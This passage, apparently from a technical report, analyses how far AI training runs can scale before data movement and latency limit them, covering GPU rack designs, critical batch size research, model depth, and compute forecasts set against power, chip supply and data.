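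For dense models, the simulated limits are 3×10^27 FLOP on V100s (the generation before the A100), 3×10^28 on A100s and 2×10^28 on H100s. For sparse models on the same chips, they are 2×10^27, 2×10^29 and 7×10^28. The dense limits are close to the formula's, which shows the algebra is sound but can't confirm the assumptions, since the two calculations share most of them.

Efficiency falls gradually past the limit. When bandwidth is the bottleneck, utilisation falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. With a fourth root, using 16 times as many chips would halve utilisation but still do eight times the work in the same time.

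The simulated chips never fail and run at constant speed. The simulation also mostly ignores the network's layout and assumes that chips have enough memory to store intermediate results instead of recomputing them. Each of these assumptions makes the simulated cluster perform better than a real one would.

To answer their second question, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph changed the hardware around the H100. The figures are limits in FLOP:

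| Hardware | Dense models | Sparse models |
|---|---|---|
| H100 nodes as sold | 2×10^28 | 7×10^28 |
| All delays cut tenfold | 1×10^29 | 7×10^28 |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4×10^29 | 7×10^29 |
| Both changes | 5×10^31 | 1×10^32 |
| Both, with unlimited network bandwidth | 9×10^31 | 6×10^32 |

Neither a faster network nor shorter delays would achieve much alone. A faster network lets the work be split into smaller pieces, but only until fixed delays take up most of the time. Shorter delays help little while chips are waiting for bandwidth. Cutting delays tenfold may also be close to the most that present technology allows, because a message between chips would then take only a few times as long as a read from a chip's own main memory. Money could run out before these technical limits are reached, since a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024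 rental prices.

### Racks of 72 chips

NVIDIA's current systems use NVLink to join 72 GPUs in a rack, instead of eight in a node. The 2024 paper does not cover these systems, so the last two rows below are new calculations that apply its formula to NVIDIA's specifications. They treat each rack as one chip and use the same batch size, number of layers, training time and 16-bit precision.

For the GB300 rack, the inputs are 180×10^15 FLOP/s, 576 TB/s of memory bandwidth and a network link of 800 gigabits per second for each GPU. The FLOP/s figure assumes no sparsity, as in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026). For the Vera Rubin rack, NVIDIA lists 288×10^15 FLOP/s, 1,400 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 32.4 TB/s of network bandwidth, counting both directions.

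| System | d′ | b′ | Time per multiplication (microseconds) | Limit from bandwidth (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 A100s | 16,700 | 401 | 89 | 3×10^28 |
| 8 H100s | 26,400 | 591 | 104 | 2×10^28 |
| 72 GPUs, GB300 | 33,300 | 625 | 7.7 | 3.5×10^30 |
| 72 GPUs, Vera Rubin | 23,700 | 411 | 1.6 | 8×10^31 |

Most of the gain comes from the size of the rack. Putting nine times as many chips in one unit multiplies its arithmetic, network and memory rates by nine, which raises the limit 81-fold. Better chips and links raise it by only another factor of about two for the GB300.

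But for both racks, latency is now a tighter constraint than bandwidth. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a multiplication and the exchange that follows it take at least 9 microseconds, however small they are. Both racks would otherwise finish their pieces sooner, so this minimum sets the efficiency limit at about 3×10^30 FLOP for either rack, more than 100 times the H100 node's limit.

This is probably several times too high. In a simulation where all links between H100s ran at NVLink speed, delays also became the bottleneck, and efficient scaling ended at 4×10^29. Treating a rack as one chip also assumes that its internal links are fast enough. The GB300's links barely are, and the Vera Rubin's would lower the bandwidth limit to about 3×10^31, though delays would still limit scaling first.

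Supply is a much nearer constraint. 박 (2026) reported on 2 December, in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, that NVIDIA ships more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month. Even with every rack running at full speed, a three-month run of 3×10^30 FLOP would need over a million racks, about a century of shipments at that rate. A three-month run of 2×10^28 FLOP would need roughly 8,800 racks, or nine months of shipments.

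In *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One*, Gherghescu, Bădoiu and colleagues (2024) designed a training run for a 100-trillion-parameter model on 1.67 million GPUs in 72-GPU racks. They split the work 18 ways with tensor parallelism, 134 ways with pipeline parallelism and 696 ways with data parallelism. With an ideal network, chips would wait for data during only 5% of each step for a dense model and 20% for a sparse one. If the links inside each rack were as slow as those outside, chips would wait during over 40% of each step for the dense model and about 75% for the sparse one.

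But their design depends on an enormous batch. Each of the 696 copies processes 32,000 tokens at a time and needs at least 134 of these pieces to keep its 134 stages busy. That comes to about 3 billion tokens per update, some 750 times the batch in the 2024 limit. Their result therefore supports the case for fast racks, but it does not show that a run with an ordinary batch could grow so large.

### Utilisation in real runs

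*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent sparse model from the AI company Reflection. Beam has 501 billion parameters, uses 23.4 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3×10^24 FLOP, roughly 1/6,000 of the H100's efficiency limit, so by the 2024 estimate data movement should not yet hold back a run of this size. Beam was trained on 47 tokens per parameter, or about 1,000 if only the parameters used for each token are counted, and both figures are well above the rule of 20.

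Sparse models like Beam bring difficulties that dense ones avoid. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), an NVIDIA report on its training software, their limits on memory, communication and computation are linked, so easing one often tightens another.

Published utilisation figures depend on what the developers count:

- *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 558 trillion FLOP/s per H100. This is 56% of the datasheet peak but 70% of the fastest rate the chip achieves on real matrix multiplications.
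- *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run on 256 GB200 GPUs whose reported utilisation was 26%. The chips were computing some intermediate results twice to save memory, and counting that work raised the figure to 33%.
- In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, utilisation can exceed 100%, because the chips work at 4-bit precision and the comparison is with their 16-bit peak.

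The 80% criterion compares a run with what a single GPU can sustain, so the 70% in *Deep Ignorance* is the most comparable figure. That is already below 80%, although the simulation predicts almost no loss at that scale. The efficiency limit is best read as the point where data movement alone would force utilisation down, even in a cluster with no other problems.

Networks cause some of those problems well before bandwidth runs out. Gopalan and Ali (2026), in *When Scaling Fails*, studied several production clusters and found that congestion, the network's layout and chips waiting for one another often dominated performance once a job went beyond a few nodes. Identical models and software scaled very differently on different networks. Good engineering can avoid much of this. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), by China Telecom and Huawei, reports that training speed rose nearly in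 proportion to the number of chips, up to thousands of Huawei's Ascend chips, for models the largest of which has more than a trillion parameters. The report gives no utilisation figure, and a cluster can scale proportionally even if every chip runs far below its peak.

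## The latency limit and the assumptions behind the forecast

Beyond the efficiency limit, a developer can still complete a larger run by adding chips, though each chip spends more of its time waiting. At the latency limit, adding chips no longer makes a larger run possible, because some of the work has to happen in sequence.

### Deriving the latency limit

Updates must run one after another because each starts from the parameters that the last one produced. Within an update, each layer needs the results of the layer before it. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified network, the forward pass goes through L blocks with two multiplications each, and the backward pass goes through the same blocks in reverse. The backward pass has twice as many multiplications, but other chips can do half of them in parallel because no other layer depends on the results. Each update therefore requires at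 least 4L multiplications in sequence.

Suppose each multiplication in the chain takes at least t_L seconds, including the exchange of results between chips. A model with N parameters, trained on 20N tokens in batches of b tokens, needs 20N / b updates. The shortest possible training time is then

(20N / b) × 4L × t_L

With Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's minimum latency of 9 microseconds and 100 blocks, an update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so at most about 2.2 billion updates fit in three months. At 4 million tokens each, these updates process 8.8×10^15 tokens, enough to train a model with about 4×10^14 (400 trillion) parameters. The training takes about 2×10^31 FLOP.

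This limit is nine times the 3×10^30 FLOP at which the same delays start to lower utilisation. Keeping every chip busy means passing about 2L microbatches through each pipeline stage, with six multiplications each, which adds up to 12L delays per update. A developer who accepts idle chips has only 4L delays and can make updates three times as fast, and the limit grows with the square of that speed.

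When bandwidth is the bottleneck, extra chips still raise the cluster's total output because they add memory and network links. But they do not reduce latency. Once latency alone accounts for the 3.6 milliseconds, doubling the cluster leaves the update time unchanged and halves utilisation. Better hardware would help, but Epoch AI found that latency had improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance.

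Nine microseconds may also be too low for a large cluster. This figure is based on the assumption that an all-reduce has the same delay however many chips take part, but NVIDIA's standard software passes results between servers along a tree, which takes longer as the tree grows. In a 2024 study of how far AI training could scale by 2030, Epoch AI put the delay at about 50 microseconds for an exchange among 16 eight-GPU servers. With everything else unchanged, that would lower the latency limit to about 7×10^29 FLOP. Larger servers, or direct connections between all of them, would avoid much of the extra delay.

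### How long a run can last

Both limits grow with the square of the training time, because a run three times as long allows a model three times as large, trained on three times as much text. The assumption of a three-month run was reasonable in 2024, when Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in 72 days, but it already looks short. Epoch AI estimates that training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year, based on 38 leading language models released since 2020.

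Epoch expects training runs to stop getting longer at around nine months, because chips and algorithms go out of date. On the current trend, runs would reach that length in about May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. The limits for a nine-month run would be nine times higher, at about 2×10^29 FLOP for efficiency and 2×10^32 FLOP for latency.

### How large a batch can be

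Both limits also grow with the square of the batch size. Each batch gives an estimate of how the parameters should change. When batches are small the estimate is noisy, and doubling the batch roughly halves the number of updates needed. Once the estimate is precise, more tokens add little. Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the term "critical batch size" in 2018 for the size at which this happens. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, express the cost of large batches with a formula based on that work:

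tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size / critical batch size)

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of updates. Making the batch ten times larger raises the token count to 11 times the minimum but reduces the number of updates by less than half.

To extrapolate, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph needed to know how the critical batch size grows with training compute. They reasoned that as a model's predictions get closer to real text, it takes more text to detect the remaining errors. From this they derived that the critical batch size grows in proportion to training compute to the power 1/6. Starting from 4 million tokens at 3×10^23 FLOP, roughly the scale of OpenAI's GPT-3, this gives about 27 million tokens at 2×10^28 FLOP.

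Two experimental studies from 2024 suggest faster growth. Zhang and colleagues found that the critical batch size grew as tokens^0.47. Bi and colleagues at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported growth proportional to compute^0.33. The table puts all three on the same scale, using the Chinchilla rule that tokens grow with the square root of compute.

| Growth rule | Batch size grows as | Efficiency limit (FLOP) |
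|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | compute^0.17 | 2×10^28 |
| Zhang and colleagues | compute^0.24 | 3×10^30 |
| Bi and colleagues | compute^0.33 | 3×10^33 |

Small differences in the exponent matter this much because a larger batch allows a larger run, which in turn allows a larger batch. Under assumptions similar to those in the last row, the latency limit could reach 3×10^36 FLOP. A run of that size would use more energy than the world consumes in a year.

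The last row is the least certain. Bi and colleagues looked for the batch size that gave the best model for a given amount of compute, which is usually smaller than the critical batch size and may not grow at the same rate. Many of their models also trained on more than 20 tokens per parameter. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph themselves call the resulting limit "rather optimistic".

Later measurements mostly support the middle row. Bergsma and colleagues trained models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters on 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. The critical batch size grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, regardless of model size. Zhang and colleagues found a similar result with a different training set-up and a stricter definition of critical batch size (the size at which training needs 20% more tokens than the minimum, instead of 100% more).

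Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured how the critical batch size changes during a single run. They continued training saved versions of the Allen Institute for AI's 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models, running each for 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. The critical size was the largest that did not noticeably worsen the model. It started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens in both models.

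These results weaken the case for the slowest growth rule, compute^(1/6). That rule relies on McCandlish's theory, which estimates the critical batch size from the noise in the corrections, and Merrill and colleagues found that this estimate was too low by several orders of magnitude. But if the critical batch size levels off, that would be a problem for very large runs, and Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether their curve is compatible with the square-root growth that others found.

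Their practical result is more encouraging. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a batch that started at about 4 million tokens and doubled twice during training. This took 43% fewer updates than a run with the batch fixed at 4 million and ended with a slightly lower training error.

Work from 2026 also points to larger batches, though only in small models:

- Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained models with 122 million to 1 billion parameters, keeping the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) constant after a short warm-up. Many developers now do this for most of a run. Small batches were more economical at first, but larger ones later needed fewer tokens to reach the same error, which contradicts the formula above.
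- *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports almost no loss of quality from batches of up to 2 million tokens in runs of 10.4 billion tokens. The formula of Zhang and colleagues puts the critical size for that much text at about 0.9 million.
- Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, fitted a new formula to 246 earlier training results. The best batch size grew as tokens^0.57, compared with tokens^0.38 in the work of Bergsma and colleagues.

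A run at the H100's efficiency limit would use about 260 trillion tokens. For that many tokens, Zhang's formula gives a critical batch size of roughly 100 million tokens, and Schaipp's gives about the same for the best batch size. Both are around four times the batch size assumed in the original forecast. But the largest model in Bergsma's study took only about 2×10^21 FLOP to train, a ten-millionth of what this run would use. The evidence therefore supports a limit well above 2×10^28 FLOP for H100s but doesn't establish its value. GPT-4's rumoured batch size of 60 million tokens may offer a hint from commercial practice.

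### How deep a model must be

Fewer layers mean a shorter chain of multiplications, so halving the number of layers would quadruple both limits. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph took their rule for depth from the models in Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla study, where the number of layers grew roughly as parameters^0.27. The rule gives about 96 layers for a model with 175 billion parameters and about 300 for one with 13 trillion.

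The formula for the latency limit uses 100 layers and 4-million-token batches at every scale, although both grow with scale under the baseline rules. This works because only the ratio of batch size to layers matters, and the two grow at similar rates. Epoch's 2024 study of scaling to 2030 assumed batches of 60 million tokens, and one of its examples implies a model with around 850 layers. That is about 70,000 tokens per layer, less than twice the 40,000 in the formula.

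The depth rule describes the depths Hoffmann and colleagues chose for their models. They did not test whether other depths would have worked as well, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on the question. If developers could keep models at about 100 layers while batches grew at the baseline rate, the latency limit would rise to about 2×10^35 FLOP. Epoch cites some evidence that models have more layers than they need. In experiments, researchers removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with little loss of quality, though the models may still have needed those layers during training.

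Comparing models of different depths fairly is also difficult, because a learning rate that suits a shallow model may not suit a deep one. CompleteP, a 2025 method by Dey and colleagues, lets developers reuse settings tuned on a small model when they train a deeper one. This should reduce the compute needed for such comparisons, but the method is designed to train deep models efficiently, so it could also encourage developers to add layers.

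### Synchronising less often

The derivation also assumes that all copies of the model combine their corrections at every update. In a looser scheme, each copy trains on its own share of the text for many updates before the copies merge their changes. DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, is the best-known method of this kind.

Merging once every 100 updates would cut traffic between copies about a hundredfold, which is useful when the copies are in different data centres, but it would not shorten the chain of multiplications within each copy. The latency limit rises only because each copy handles less of the text. If eight copies each train on an eighth of the text, each makes an eighth as many updates in sequence, which could raise the limit up to 64-fold.

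Less frequent synchronisation gives the full gain only if the merged model learns as much from each token as a synchronised one. Copies drift apart between merges, and if that slows learning, the developer has to train on more tokens to compensate, as with an oversized batch. The question is therefore much the same as for the critical batch size: how much text can a run process in parallel before the model learns less from each token?

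### The forecast and the record so far

In 2024, Epoch AI expected training runs to reach 2×10^28 FLOP in around three years, but its own inputs give about four. The largest known run had used about 5×10^25 FLOP. A 400-fold increase from there takes 3.7 years at fivefold annual growth or 4.3 years at fourfold, so the forecast date should have been late 2028. Similarly, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's estimate of seven years to reach the latency limit should have been eight or nine.

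The largest known training run is now xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Two years of growth at the rates assumed in 2024 would have produced a run of 8×10^26 to 1.25×10^27 FLOP, so the largest known run is somewhat smaller than forecast. Companies rarely publish these figures, so a larger run may exist.

Starting in December 2026 from Grok 4's total, fivefold annual growth would reach 2×10^28 in early 2029.

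Data centres are likely to be large enough for such a run before anyone attempts one. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, it could perform about 5×10^27 FLOP in three months, a quarter of the efficiency limit. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, enough for about 1.2×10^28 FLOP in the same time.

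By then, however, the H100's limit will apply to few of the largest clusters. Blackwell chips already account for most new spending on AI chips, and NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks have an estimated efficiency limit more than 100 times higher. The forecast of 2×10^28 was for eight-GPU servers, which developers will probably replace before any run gets that large.

### Power, chips and data

Epoch's 2024 study estimated the largest training run that each of several constraints would allow by 2030:

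| Constraint | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Training data | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Latency | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that runs of about 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would be the first constraint and chips the second. Such a run would need about 6 gigawatts for roughly seven months. At the same efficiency and over the same period, a run at the latency limit of 2×10^31 FLOP would need 600 gigawatts, more than the 477 gigawatts that the United States generated on average in 2023. It would also need about 9×10^15 tokens, towards the upper end of the 4×10^14 to 2×10^16 tokens that Epoch expected to be available.

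Chip supply has so far grown about as fast as the study assumed. Its assumptions about production and chip speed imply that the computing power of newly made chips would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. Epoch AI now estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

That is half the growth rate of training compute. Longer runs have made up part of the difference, and the rest has to come from sources such as lower precision or giving a single run a larger share of the world's chips. None of these can continue indefinitely. If training compute grew from Grok 4's total only as fast as chip sales, training runs would reach 2×10^28 FLOP around the end of 2030.
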